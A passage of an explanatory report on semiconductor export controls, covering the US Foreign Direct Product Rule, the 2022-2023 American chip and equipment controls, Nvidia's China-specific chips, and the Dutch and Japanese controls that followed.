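The EU has since used the method again. *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the trade software company AEB, explains that the latest EU update took effect on 20 November 2026 and covers more equipment for EUV lithography, EUV masks, single-wafer cleaning, and depositing molybdenum and ruthenium. The update also expands the entry for advanced chips. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the update again combines changes agreed in the regimes with extra commitments by EU countries.

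Russia can therefore still delay these controls but no longer keep them out of European law. The EU's common controls came 14 months after the American ones, although some member states had moved earlier. The workaround covers most of the important suppliers even if India, South Africa and other Wassenaar members do nothing, because nearly all the leading makers of chipmaking equipment outside China are in the EU, the United States and Japan.

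Each Wassenaar member decides for itself whether to license a sale. A Dutch company that wants to sell newly listed cleaning equipment to a Chinese factory must now ask its own government for a licence. The Dutch government can still approve the sale, and neither the United States nor any other member can veto it.

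## How does the Foreign Direct Product Rule reach goods made in allied countries?

The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) lets the United States require a Dutch or Japanese company to get an American export licence for some goods because their makers used American technology, software or equipment. This is in addition to any Dutch or Japanese export licence, which the United States cannot veto. The rule can apply even if the goods contain nothing American and never enter the United States. Since 2020 the United States has extended the rule to Huawei, Russia, advanced chips and chipmaking machines, while exempting many allies from parts of it.

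### When a foreign good comes under American law

American licensing rules for dual-use goods apply only to items that are "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an item outside the United States can fall into this category in three ways:

- **American origin.** An American etching machine stays under American rules wherever it goes, so a Korean owner may need a licence to resell it to China.
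- **American content.** A foreign machine comes under the rules if controlled American parts or software exceed a set share of its value. This is the de minimis rule.
- **American production methods.** A foreign product can come under the rules because of the technology or equipment that its maker used. This is the FDPR.

An item subject to the regulations does not always need a licence, so BIS can exempt an ally's exporters and still claim jurisdiction over their goods.

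### Counting the American parts

The de minimis threshold for controlled American content is usually 25% of the product's value, or 10% if the product is going to one of a few heavily embargoed countries such as Iran. The exporter calculates the share by dividing the total market value of that content by the value of the finished product. Content counts only if it would itself need a licence for the product's destination.

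Suppose a Dutch company wants to sell a $60 million DUV lithography machine to a Chinese chip factory, and controlled American parts account for $6 million, or 10%, of its value. With a 25% threshold, the de minimis rule does not cover the machine, because the American parts would have to be worth more than $15 million. With a zero threshold, the rule would cover the machine even if it contained only one controlled part worth $500.

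BIS has applied both thresholds to machines of this kind. In May 2024 the threshold was zero for certain immersion lithography machines, which print through a layer of water, if the buyer would use them to make advanced logic chips. But the zero threshold did not apply if the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list. Japan had done so in July 2023 and, according to BIS, the Netherlands did so on 9 September 2024. The machine in the example would therefore have come under American rules in May 2024. By October the threshold for Dutch exports was back at 25%, and the company needed permission from the Dutch government instead.

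A supplier can also get below the 25% threshold by replacing some of its American parts, but with a zero threshold it has to replace every controlled one.

### From sensitive technology to Huawei

The FDPR can cover a product with no American parts. It applies to a "direct product" of American technology or software, such as a machine that a foreign company builds from controlled American designs. It also applies to a factory's output if the factory, or a "major component" of it, is a direct product of listed American technology. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential for making the product, including testing equipment. A single American deposition machine on a foreign production line can therefore bring the line's output under the rule.

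Each version of the rule has one test for the product and another for its destination or buyer, and it applies only to sales that meet both. The product test depends on how the item was made and, in most versions, what kind of item it is.

The first version of the Foreign Direct Product Rule dates from 1959. Voetelink (2023), in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law*, explains that the rule treats sensitive foreign goods made with sensitive American technology much as if they came from the United States. Apart from the 1982 pipeline dispute, it caused little trouble for sixty years. Teter (2026), in *Out of Control*, dates the major change to 2020, when the Trump administration used the rule to restrict ordinary commerce with particular companies.

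BIS put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019. That restricted American shipments, but Huawei could still design its own chips and have a foreign foundry make them. In May 2020 BIS extended the FDPR to items that Huawei had designed or produced, if their manufacture depended on listed American technology or equipment. Huawei could still buy chips that another company had designed, even if they came from the same foundry. In August BIS extended the rule again, to cover items designed by any company if Huawei was a buyer, intermediary or end user, or if the item would go into Huawei's equipment.

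### Russia, then China

In February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS introduced two versions of the rule aimed at Russia, and it added Belarus a week later. These were the first versions to cover whole countries. BIS exempted partners that had committed to substantially similar controls, and a year later the exempt partners included the entire EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A German company selling to Russia therefore had to satisfy German officials but did not need BIS's permission under these versions.

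The China versions of October 2022 had no such list of exempt partners. One covered advanced chips and the computers that contain them, and another covered items for Chinese supercomputers. BIS also extended the Entity List version to 28 Chinese organisations, marked with a new "Footnote 4". The changes took effect on 21 October, two weeks after the first of the other new chip controls, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Exempting Taiwan would have defeated much of the purpose, because Taiwanese factories made so many of the chips.

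By August 2026 the regulation contained thirteen versions of the rule. In this table, "American methods" means that the maker used listed American technology, software or equipment. The listed technologies differ by version.

| Version | Product test | Destination or buyer test |
|---|---|---|
| National security (1959) | Goods controlled for national security, made by American methods | China, Russia and certain other countries |
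| Satellites | Listed satellite items made by American methods | Mainly countries under an American arms embargo, including China |
| Military items | Listed, less sensitive military items made by American methods | A wider group of countries, including China |
| Entity List, Footnote 1 (2020) | Any item made by American methods | Huawei and listed affiliates |
| Russia and Belarus (2022) | Items on the Commerce Control List or extra lists, made by American methods | Russia, Belarus and occupied Crimea |
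| Russian and Belarusian military, Footnote 3 (2022) | Any item made by American methods | Named military and procurement organisations |
| Advanced computing (2022) | Advanced chips, related computers and technology, made by American methods | At first China; in the 2026 text, any country |
| Supercomputer (2022) | Any item made by American methods | Use in a supercomputer in China or Macau |
| Entity List, Footnote 4 (2022) | Any item made by American methods | Named Chinese organisations |
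| Iran (2023) | Many listed items made by American methods | Iran or its government |
| Chipmaking equipment (2024) | Certain advanced machines made by American methods, or containing a part made that way | China, Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo |
| Entity List, Footnote 5 (2024) | A wider range of chipmaking machines and parts, with the same two links | Named organisations and, later, any advanced chip factory in those countries |
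| AI model weights (2025) | The trained parameters of certain AI models, produced with controlled advanced chips | Any country |

A January 2025 rule gave the advanced computing and model weights versions of the Foreign Direct Product Rule their worldwide scope. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the January rule, but the wording was still in the regulation in August 2026.

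### A Chinese chip made in Taiwan

Suppose a Chinese company designs a processor, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan and ships it straight to China. The chip is not of American origin and contains no American parts, so the de minimis rule does not apply. But TSMC's production line includes American machines that it needs to make the chip, and that is the link the FDPR requires. Whether TSMC needs an American licence then depends on the chip and the customer:

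| Chip | Customer or use | American licence? |
|---|---|---|
| AI processor above the performance thresholds | Any company in China | Yes, under the advanced computing version |
| Ordinary phone chip | Huawei | Yes, under Footnote 1 |
| Ordinary phone chip | An unlisted Chinese phone maker | No |
| Ordinary server chip | A Chinese supercomputer | Yes, under the supercomputer version |

When a foundry wants to export certain advanced logic chips, BIS presumes that they are restricted data-centre processors unless the foundry can show otherwise. TSMC therefore cannot rely only on the customer's description of the chip.

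The advanced computing version can also apply before TSMC has made anything. If a Chinese company in China uses listed American software to produce design data, BIS claims authority over some of the data the company sends to a foundry in Taiwan for making masks and wafers.

### The equipment rules of December 2024

By late 2024, BIS had found that Chinese chipmakers of concern were still buying foreign machines that depended on American technology or components. It responded with two more versions of the rule, set out in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The equipment version covers certain advanced machines going anywhere in China. The Footnote 5 version covers many machines and parts that are less advanced, but at first it applied only to sales involving organisations with a Footnote 5 label on the Entity List. BIS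 gave that label to nine of the 140 organisations it added to the list at the same time, and to some already on it.

Both versions added a new link to the United States. They cover a machine if it contains any component, even a single chip, from a factory that uses American equipment. BIS had concluded that American tools were so common in chip factories that exporters should presume any chip had been made with at least one. An exporter can try to prove otherwise, but it would have to trace the production of every chip in the machine. Modern chipmaking machines are full of electronics, so almost any foreign machine of a listed type will meet the product test.

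BIS also set a zero de minimis threshold for these machines if they contain a controlled American chip. Otherwise, a machine with a foreign chip could have come under the FDPR while an identical machine with an American chip was exempt from US controls because the chip made up too small a share of the machine's value.

#### Who is exempt

BIS exempted exporters in 33 countries from the equipment version's licence requirement. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*, a copy of the list checked in December 2025, still had the same 33 names:

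- every EU member except Cyprus and Malta
- Britain, Iceland, Norway and Switzerland
- Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand

The list of exempt countries omits South Korea and Taiwan, although both were exempt from the Russia versions of the rule. It also omits Singapore and Malaysia. BIS justified the list by saying that the governments on it belonged to multilateral export control regimes and had the legal authority to control the most important machines. Membership alone doesn't explain the list, because South Korea also belongs to one of these regimes, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

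A country outside the list can also become exempt from the equipment version by adopting equivalent controls. In either case, the exemption does not cover exporters that are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. This version therefore does not require ASML to obtain an American licence to ship from the Netherlands, but a Chinese company's Dutch subsidiary would need one.

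Footnote 5 has more complicated exemptions, which depend on both the exporter's location and its nationality. A Malaysian company shipping from Malaysia needs an American licence for the whole range of machines. A Japanese company's Malaysian factory needs one for only one category. If the Japanese company ships from Japan, Footnote 5 does not require a licence.

If the DUV machine in the earlier example is sold to a Footnote 5 chipmaker, the chips inside it will normally bring it under American jurisdiction, whatever its American parts are worth. But because of the exemption, a Dutch company shipping it from the Netherlands does not need a licence under Footnote 5. Under the December 2024 rules, the United States therefore claims jurisdiction over many Dutch and Japanese machines but largely leaves the Dutch and Japanese governments to decide whether they can be sold.

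### Why foreign firms comply

BIS can cut a Korean manufacturer off from American goods, though it cannot seize a machine in the company's factory. For most chip companies, losing those goods is the more serious threat. A foundry needs American machines, spare parts and software to keep operating, and an equipment maker needs American components. A company that defied BIS over its sales to China could therefore put the rest of its business at risk.

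BIS also imposes large fines. Seagate, which makes hard disk drives, coated its disks with equipment in Singapore. That equipment was a direct product of listed American technology, so selling the drives to Huawei came under the FDPR, even though Seagate had been allowed to send the equipment to Singapore and the drives themselves were not on the Commerce Control List. Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million, which BIS called its largest standalone administrative penalty, according to WireScreen, a business data company. Seagate is incorporated in Ireland but run from California, which made it much easier for BIS to penalize than a company with little business in the United States.

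Individual managers can also face criminal charges, with up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. The Justice Department claims the power to prosecute foreigners who cause someone else to break the rules. Teter reports that the government has warned foreign institutions that they could become "the next example of U.S. enforcement against a foreign party".

"Knowledge" of a forbidden buyer or use includes having reason to know, so companies cannot protect themselves by avoiding awkward questions. In December 2024 BIS published eight new warning signs. One is that a distributor with no factory orders a machine that the maker normally customises for its user. Another is that a new customer's managers or engineers also work for a company on the Entity List. Exporters have to resolve such doubts before shipping.

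The regulation states that complying with foreign law does not excuse a firm for breaking American rules, or vice versa. A Taiwanese company can therefore have a valid Taiwanese licence and still break American law.

### The dispute over jurisdiction

The European Community's 1982 objections apply to much of the modern rule. When a Taiwanese foundry sells a Chinese-designed chip to a Chinese buyer, the sale takes place outside the United States and neither company is American. The only link to the United States is the American technology used to make the chip. Voetelink calls this link "the thinnest nexus with the US imaginable".

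The United States defends the rule under the protective principle, which covers foreign threats to a state's security. BIS has cited national security for each recent version of the rule, and Voetelink suspects that the agency learned from 1982, when Reagan relied on his foreign policy powers instead. For the chip versions, BIS cites surveillance in China and the danger of new weapons. It also cites "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, as a reason to worry about civilian factories.

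Voetelink accepts this defence in principle but finds it stronger for some versions of the rule than for others. States have long used the protective principle against espionage, and the American fear that China could spy through Huawei's network equipment fits that use. The development of AI chips is much further from the traditional cases. Voetelink therefore thinks the United States should explain in more detail how each version protects its security, and that good reasons would persuade other countries better than exempting a few of them.

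Teter goes further, arguing that the Entity List versions probably violate international law already or soon will. Under them, a French company might need an American licence to sell a robot vacuum cleaner to a listed Chinese computer company, because of the chips inside the vacuum. This objection is fair for Footnotes 1 and 4, which don't limit the type of product. Teter also applies it to Footnote 5, the version that matters most to allied equipment makers, but it doesn't hold there because BIS limited Footnote 5 to chipmaking machines and their parts.

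Teter also doubts that the US government is acting in good faith. In a dispute between Russia and Ukraine, a World Trade Organization panel held that governments may generally define their own essential security interests, but may not relabel trade interests as security interests. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It then suspended this "Affiliates Rule" until 9 November 2026 as part of a deal in which China eased restrictions on rare earth exports. Teter takes the deal as evidence of an economic motive. But weapons makers also need rare earths, so a government could accept such a deal for security reasons.

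No court is likely to settle whether the rule is lawful. The International Court of Justice would need American consent to hear the case. The United States has blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which now has no judges, so any government that loses a case there can suspend the ruling indefinitely by appealing. American judges usually defer to the president on national security. Allied governments that want to limit the rule therefore have to negotiate with Washington.

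### How an exemption becomes leverage

The Japanese firm that could backfill an American rival's sales of etching machines would lose those Chinese sales if the FDPR covered its machines and it obeyed, whether or not Tokyo acted. If Washington then offered an exemption in return for a similar Japanese control, Tokyo would give up much less by accepting than it would without the FDPR, because the sales would already be at risk and its own officials would decide on the licences.

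The conditions for exemption have varied. Governments had to commit to similar controls to be exempt from the Russia versions. The zero threshold for lithography machines no longer applied once the exporting country put the machine on its own control list. By contrast, the 33 countries exempt from the equipment version do not have to match every American restriction. Washington's leverage over them comes mainly from the possibility that BIS will shorten the list of exempt countries or write a new version of the rule without one.

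The exemption lets a Japanese company ship a machine from Japan to a Footnote 5 chipmaker if Japan does not control that machine, even when its American competitor cannot. The FDPR could have stopped this backfilling. South Korea and Taiwan have a more direct reason to adopt equivalent controls, since their exporters of the most advanced machines need American licences until those governments do.

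Threats to remove an exemption also have limits, because applying the FDPR to Washington's closest allies could revive the quarrel of 1982 and give their companies a reason to drop American technology. Teter warns that factory owners may come to see American equipment as a liability, because BIS can restrict their customers years after they bought the equipment. For now, though, avoiding American technology would be very difficult, because an equipment maker would have to replace its controlled American parts and also find chips from a factory that used no American tools.

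## What did the United States control on its own in 2022 and 2023?

On 7 October 2022 the United States announced that exporters would need licences to send China advanced AI chips, certain chipmaking machines, and any American goods for factories that make advanced chips. It also restricted Americans from helping those factories, even if they worked for foreign companies and handled foreign goods. These controls took effect before any ally had agreed to match them. A year later, after Nvidia had designed slightly slower chips for China that fell outside the controls, the United States rewrote the test for which chips were covered. It also extended the controls to more machines and more countries.

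### The chip test of 2022

The new control applied to chips that met two conditions. First, a chip needed a processing power score of at least 4,800. BIS calculated the score by multiplying the number of operations the chip could perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip would reach 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. Second, the chip had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, not counting its working memory.

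Connection speed matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once. The chips constantly exchange results, and they spend more time waiting if their connections are slow. So a fast processor with slow connections is less useful for training, though it can still do a great deal.

BIS's default was to refuse licences to export these chips to China. It also required licences for many less powerful chips if the exporter knew they would go into a Chinese supercomputer. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit calculations a second within 41,600 cubic feet.

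### Factories and machines

The controls on factories depended on what a Chinese plant made:

| Product | Threshold in October 2022 |
|---|---|
| Logic chips, which process data | Transistors that rise above the wafer's surface, or a 16/14-nanometre process or smaller |
| DRAM, a computer's working memory | 18 nanometres or less, measured as half the distance between repeated features |
| NAND, memory that keeps data without power | 128 layers or more |

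If a factory made any of these products, American suppliers needed a licence to send it anything for developing or producing chips. A supplier that did not know what the factory made still needed a licence for listed chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology. Companies asked BIS to publish a list of the factories, because two exporters could investigate the same customer and reach different conclusions. BIS preferred to add factories to the Entity List as it identified them, and exporters still had to check the rest themselves.

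BIS also added an entry to the control list for eleven kinds of chipmaking deposition machine. American firms had most of the market for deposition machines. Some of the listed machines laid down cobalt or tungsten for the tiny contacts and wires that connect transistors, and others built up films a fraction of an atomic layer at a time.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its targets as "key gateway items" that China needed but did not make, which did not rule out suppliers in other countries. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) records objections that several entries covered tools available outside the United States and used for older chips. One commenter pointed out that factories had used tungsten deposition machines for more than two decades, on chips of 90 nanometres and larger. BIS narrowed the wording on tungsten and dropped an entry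 for a type of cobalt deposition because it also covered machines for older chips. Chinese factories may therefore have had foreign alternatives to at least some of the tools on the original list.

The rule also dealt with China's own equipment makers by requiring American suppliers to obtain a licence to send China any item for developing or producing chipmaking machines, even simple ones. An agreement with allies cannot stop a Chinese firm from making replacements for the equipment they withhold, but a shortage of parts might slow it down. The restriction also affected Western equipment makers that bought components from Chinese workshops. In 2023 BIS limited the restriction to items on the control list and gave companies from the United States and partner countries until the end of 2025 to find other suppliers or obtain licences.

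### Americans working for foreign companies

The rule on "U.S. persons" applied to people and companies, so it could restrict a sale that involved no American goods. It covered American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, American companies, and anyone in the United States. They needed a licence to ship a foreign machine to an advanced Chinese chip factory, help arrange the shipment, or service the machine there.

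For example, a Dutch company might sell a Chinese factory a machine that was outside American jurisdiction. The sale could be legal under Dutch law, but an American manager would need a licence to approve it, and an American engineer would need one to repair the machine. Equipment makers often keep staff at customers' factories, so the rule could disrupt maintenance of machines that China already had as well as new sales.

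This restriction took effect on 12 October, five days after the announcement, according to a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022). That day ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it worked out which factories the rule covered. ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (2022), a note to the law firm's clients, predicted "total chaos for a while".

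Congress had authorised controls on Americans' activities connected with weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence. These controls generally applied only if the person knew about the forbidden use, but BIS required a licence even if the American did not know what the factory's chips were for. It argued that advanced chips could help China design nuclear weapons and missiles, and that China's policy of military-civil fusion made the chips' final use hard to identify. One commenter noted that no ally had told its own citizens that supporting an advanced chip factory could in itself amount to supporting such weapons.

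In October 2023 BIS exempted Americans who worked for companies headquartered in the United States or in a long list of partner countries, unless a company from China or another arms-embargoed country owned a majority of the employer. The exemption let American engineers at ASML return to work that Dutch law allowed, but it did not cover those at Chinese companies. BIS said it "highly discourages" Americans from giving up their nationality to keep helping China's military advance, and warned them not to assume that they could come back to the United States.

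### How Nvidia got below the limit

After the 2022 rule, Nvidia made two chips for China, the A800 and the H800, which were versions of its A100 and H100 with slower connections to other chips. The table shows the results of both tests, based on Nvidia's specifications. Performance density, which BIS introduced in 2023, is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

| Chip | Processing score | Main link to other chips | Performance density | Licence for China under the 2022 test? | Under the 2023 test? |
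|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | about 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | about 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | about 19 | No | Yes |

The H800 had more than three times the processing score of the A100, yet Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence. A chip was controlled only if it met both of BIS's conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the controls by slowing the chip's connections without reducing its processing power. BIS later acknowledged that chips outside its 2022 limits could be nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones.

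BIS announced a new test on 17 October 2023, and it took effect a month later (Covington, *US Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing*, 2023). The new test dropped connection speed (Covington, 2023; National Law Review, 2023), which was enough on its own to cover the A800 and H800. It kept the limit of 4,800 but renamed the score "total processing performance" and defined it more precisely, because companies had complained that nobody agreed on what counted as an operation.

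The performance density threshold addressed another workaround, which was to split a powerful chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia cut the A100 design in half, each half would score about 2,500, far below the 4,800 threshold, but a customer could buy two to get the same total processing power. Each half would also have half the area, so its density would stay at about 6.0. The 2023 rule required a licence for data-centre chips that scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 5.92, so it would still cover the half-size chips.

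BIS created a lower tier for less capable data-centre chips:

| Processing score | Performance density | Requirement for sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait 25 days, or apply for a licence |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait 25 days, or apply for a licence |

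If BIS objected to a notification, the exporter could not use the exception. Chips designed for other uses, such as gaming, were exempt from these limits if they scored below 4,800. Exporters could use the notification procedure for those that scored 4,800 or higher.

The new test still allowed a large, relatively slow chip. A chip that scored just under 2,400 could avoid both tiers if its area was more than about 750 square millimetres, which would put its density below 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 with a density of about 2.9, so it initially needed no licence. But Nvidia gave up much more performance with the H20 than it had with the H800, whose processing score was more than six times as high.

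### More countries and more machines

The October 2022 chip control applied only to China until BIS added Macau in January 2023. By October 2023, BIS had seen reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It therefore extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS also required a licence for sales elsewhere if the buyer's headquarters or parent company was in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

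For most of the added countries, BIS would by default approve an application unless the buyer had such a parent. The requirement was meant mainly to show officials where the chips were going. Even so, companies in countries that were not the target now had to wait for American permission.

BIS also expanded its equipment controls. It moved the special China entry into its ordinary entries for chipmaking equipment and added machines for etching, lithography and growing crystal layers, along with more kinds of deposition equipment. These controls applied to Macau and all the countries under an American arms embargo. BIS said that, with limited exceptions, factories used the new items only for advanced logic chips.

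The new controls on etching machines depended on allied cooperation. BIS had removed an earlier control on dry etching machines in 2015 because countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement also supplied them. The new entries covered only highly precise machines, which BIS said were available solely from Wassenaar members. Those members could therefore adopt a common control, but one such as Japan could also undo the American control by continuing to sell.

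BIS set the de minimis threshold for some lithography machines at zero without waiting for the Dutch government, so Dutch machines could require an American license.

### Why Washington did not wait

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had announced a change of policy in September 2022. The United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now wanted "as large a lead as possible". Slow negotiations would give China time to catch up. CoCom had taken more than a year to revise its lists, and by 2022 Russia could veto any addition to Wassenaar's.

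BIS also feared that advance notice would set off a rush of orders. It told commenters that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire important chipmaking machines and stockpile parts for supercomputers. For the same reason, it issued the rule without inviting public comment beforehand, and the equipment controls took effect on the day of the announcement. Goods already at the dock, on board or on their way to a port of export on 7 October could still be exported under the old rules if they left by 7 November.

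This is a good argument for not announcing a control months in advance, but a less convincing one for acting alone. Chinese factories could no longer stockpile the restricted American machines, but they could still order from Dutch and Japanese suppliers until those governments acted. They could also tell from the American rules what kinds of machine they might soon be unable to buy.

Moving first could also help with diplomacy, by showing allies that the United States would accept losses itself. The first equipment list focused on a field that American firms dominated. Lam Research, a large American maker of etching and deposition machines, said in October 2022 that it expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion in sales in 2023. Asking ASML to give up Chinese customers would have been harder while Lam was still serving them. But those losses also gave Washington an urgent reason to want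 allied controls, and foreign competitors had more to gain if their governments refused to adopt them.

#### What allies had heard

BIS described the new chip control as unilateral. It said that the United States had "frequently and consistently" raised concerns about China's military modernisation, and that its officials had signalled in speeches in 2022 that more controls were coming. These general warnings did not amount to an agreement on which machines to restrict.

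Many companies objected that Congress had told BIS to prefer multilateral controls. They argued that acting alone would alienate allies and encourage foreign manufacturers to design products without American parts. BIS replied that the law allowed it to act first when national security required it, and promised to replace its chip control with a multilateral one if an international regime adopted such a control. In 2023 it still said it was acting "in anticipation of formal multilateral regime adoption". There was little chance of that because Russia was a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

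The objection about allies was stronger than BIS's reply suggests. In CoCom, Japan or the Netherlands could have argued over the wording of a control and vetoed it before it took effect. In October 2022, Washington had already chosen the target, the technical limits and the starting date. Allied governments could still refuse to copy the American rules, but some of their companies had to obey parts of those rules immediately. BIS made changes after complaints, most usefully for American staff at allied firms, but that took a year.

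### What remains in late 2026

Most of these controls are still in force, and BIS has tightened several of them. For example, it replaced the DRAM threshold with measures of cell size and density in December 2024 and added new limits on data centres in November 2026. Other controls have been relaxed. The exemption for Americans at allied firms has narrowed the U.S. persons rule, and the zero threshold no longer applies to Dutch exports of the lithography machines that the Netherlands now controls. In the largest relaxation, in January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China certain data-centre chips, including Nvidia's H200, and began to consider applications case by case.

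## How did the Netherlands and Japan come to adopt similar controls?

In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government stopped granting licences to export EUV lithography machines to China. In January 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding with Washington, which they did not publish. Later that year, the Netherlands began to require export licences for the best DUV machines too, and Japan did the same for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Their controls share many technical details with the American ones, but they name no target country and leave more to the judgement of licensing officials.

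### The first Dutch refusal

For most of the 2010s the Netherlands let advanced chipmaking technology go to China unimpeded, according to CSIS. The government could block EUV machines without a new law. They were already on the Wassenaar list, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to export them, and the government could withhold it.

The Trump administration reportedly persuaded Dutch leaders by showing them classified intelligence on the dangers of China acquiring ASML's technology. In an internal memo dated October 2020, the Dutch defence ministry concluded that further exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO country would have to defend itself against advanced weapons. The ministry also noted that the United States, "our most important strategic security partner", had emphatically appealed to the Netherlands not to export EUV technology.

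DUV machines could still go to China. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all refuse by default to license exports of EUV and immersion DUV machines to China. It expected this to slow Chinese production of 7- and 5-nanometre chips, partly because Chinese factories would struggle to repair or replace the machines they had. Washington therefore had a fairly precise request in mind well before it introduced its own controls in October 2022.

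### An agreement without a text

The three governments reached their agreement in late January 2023. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a paper written soon afterwards, reports that some officials preferred to call it an "understanding" because they still had details to settle. None of the governments would discuss its contents, probably to make China less likely to retaliate. CSIS thinks Washington's willingness to keep the contents secret helped secure the deal.

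People with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to restrict exports of advanced lithography equipment to China and to stop their companies from taking over sales that American companies had given up.

The second term addressed a longer-term danger than the loss of a few orders. Dutch and Japanese firms had little reason to spend billions developing machines for markets that American companies dominated. But if the American companies had to leave China, a Dutch or Japanese rival could develop such a machine, earn back the cost there without American competition, and then challenge them elsewhere. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American equipment by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

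CSIS inferred the other terms from the machines that Dutch and Japanese firms made, the rules Washington had just adopted, and the powers available under Dutch law. The Dutch were already withholding EUV lithography machines, and the oldest type still on sale, from the mid-1980s, was useless for advanced chips. That left three kinds of DUV machine. The Chinese company SMEE was already marketing versions of the two older kinds, though much inferior ones. The American commission had singled out the newest kind, immersion machines, so CSIS expected the three governments to restrict those.

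This was a good guess, but the first Dutch rule covered only the most accurate immersion machines. CSIS also expected the allies to copy the American practice of treating foreign-owned factories in China more leniently than Chinese-owned ones. The published Dutch and Japanese rules don't make this distinction, although officials could still do so when deciding on individual licences.

### Japan's 23 types of equipment

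Japan published a draft on 31 March 2023 and the final rule on 23 May, to take effect two months later. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) sorted the equipment by production step in METI's *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023), its official summary:

| Step | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 | Machines that lay down ruthenium from organic metal compounds |
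| Lithography | 4 | Immersion DUV machines |
| Etching | 3 | Wet etching that removes silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon |
| Cleaning | 3 | Machines that wash wafers one at a time and treat the surface before drying |
| Annealing (heat treatment) | 1 | Certain machines that heat wafers in a vacuum |
| Inspection | 1 | Machines that test masks for EUV lithography |

The examples come from *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023), a law firm's guide to the draft. The guide describes the new items as mainly equipment in which Japanese industry has an advantage. That fits cleaning equipment and the coating machines for EUV resist that Japan also listed under lithography, but it fits deposition less well, since American firms dominate that market. Almost half of Japan's list is deposition equipment,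 where Japanese companies were more likely to backfill for American firms than to lead. The American list of October 2022 also had eleven kinds of deposition machine, though the entries may not match one for one.

Japan's controls apply to every destination and do not name China, but they put it in a stricter licensing group. Yasutoshi Nishimura, the minister responsible, said, "We do not have one particular country in mind with these measures." But Jiji Press, in the headline of *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023), described the rule as made with exports to China in mind. It reported a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Sales to China needed the ministry's individual permission, though Nakagawa and colleagues add that an exporter could seek a licence covering repeated sales to an established Chinese customer.

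### The Dutch line through DUV lithography

The Dutch rule, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, the official gazette, 2023), took effect on 1 September 2023. It covers some immersion lithography machines, three kinds of deposition equipment, and pellicles (the thin films that protect EUV masks) and the machines that make them. It also covers specially designed parts, software and technology.

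The rule identifies an immersion machine by two measurements. One is the smallest feature that it can print, which the government calculates as:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. The control applies only if the formula gives a result of 45 nanometres or less. For an immersion machine with 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.35, the result is about 36. With air between the lens and the wafer, the aperture cannot exceed 1, so the result for a dry machine with the same light cannot be below 48. The formula therefore separates immersion machines from all the older DUV types.

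The other measurement is overlay, the error in placing a new pattern on top of one that the same machine printed earlier. Chipmakers can print several patterns in turn to make features smaller than a DUV machine can print in one go, but only if the patterns line up. The 2023 Dutch rule covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. Japan's first rule used the same formula with no overlay limit, so it covered immersion machines that ASML could still sell without a Dutch licence.

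The Dutch government expected about 24 licence applications at first and then 20 a year. It said the rule affected only a small part of the companies' product ranges.

#### How the lists converged

Both governments have revised their rules since:

| In force | Country | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | Adds immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres |
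| 8 September 2024 | Japan | Limits its immersion control to an overlay of 2.40 nanometres or less; adds quantum computers and know-how for gate-all-around transistors |
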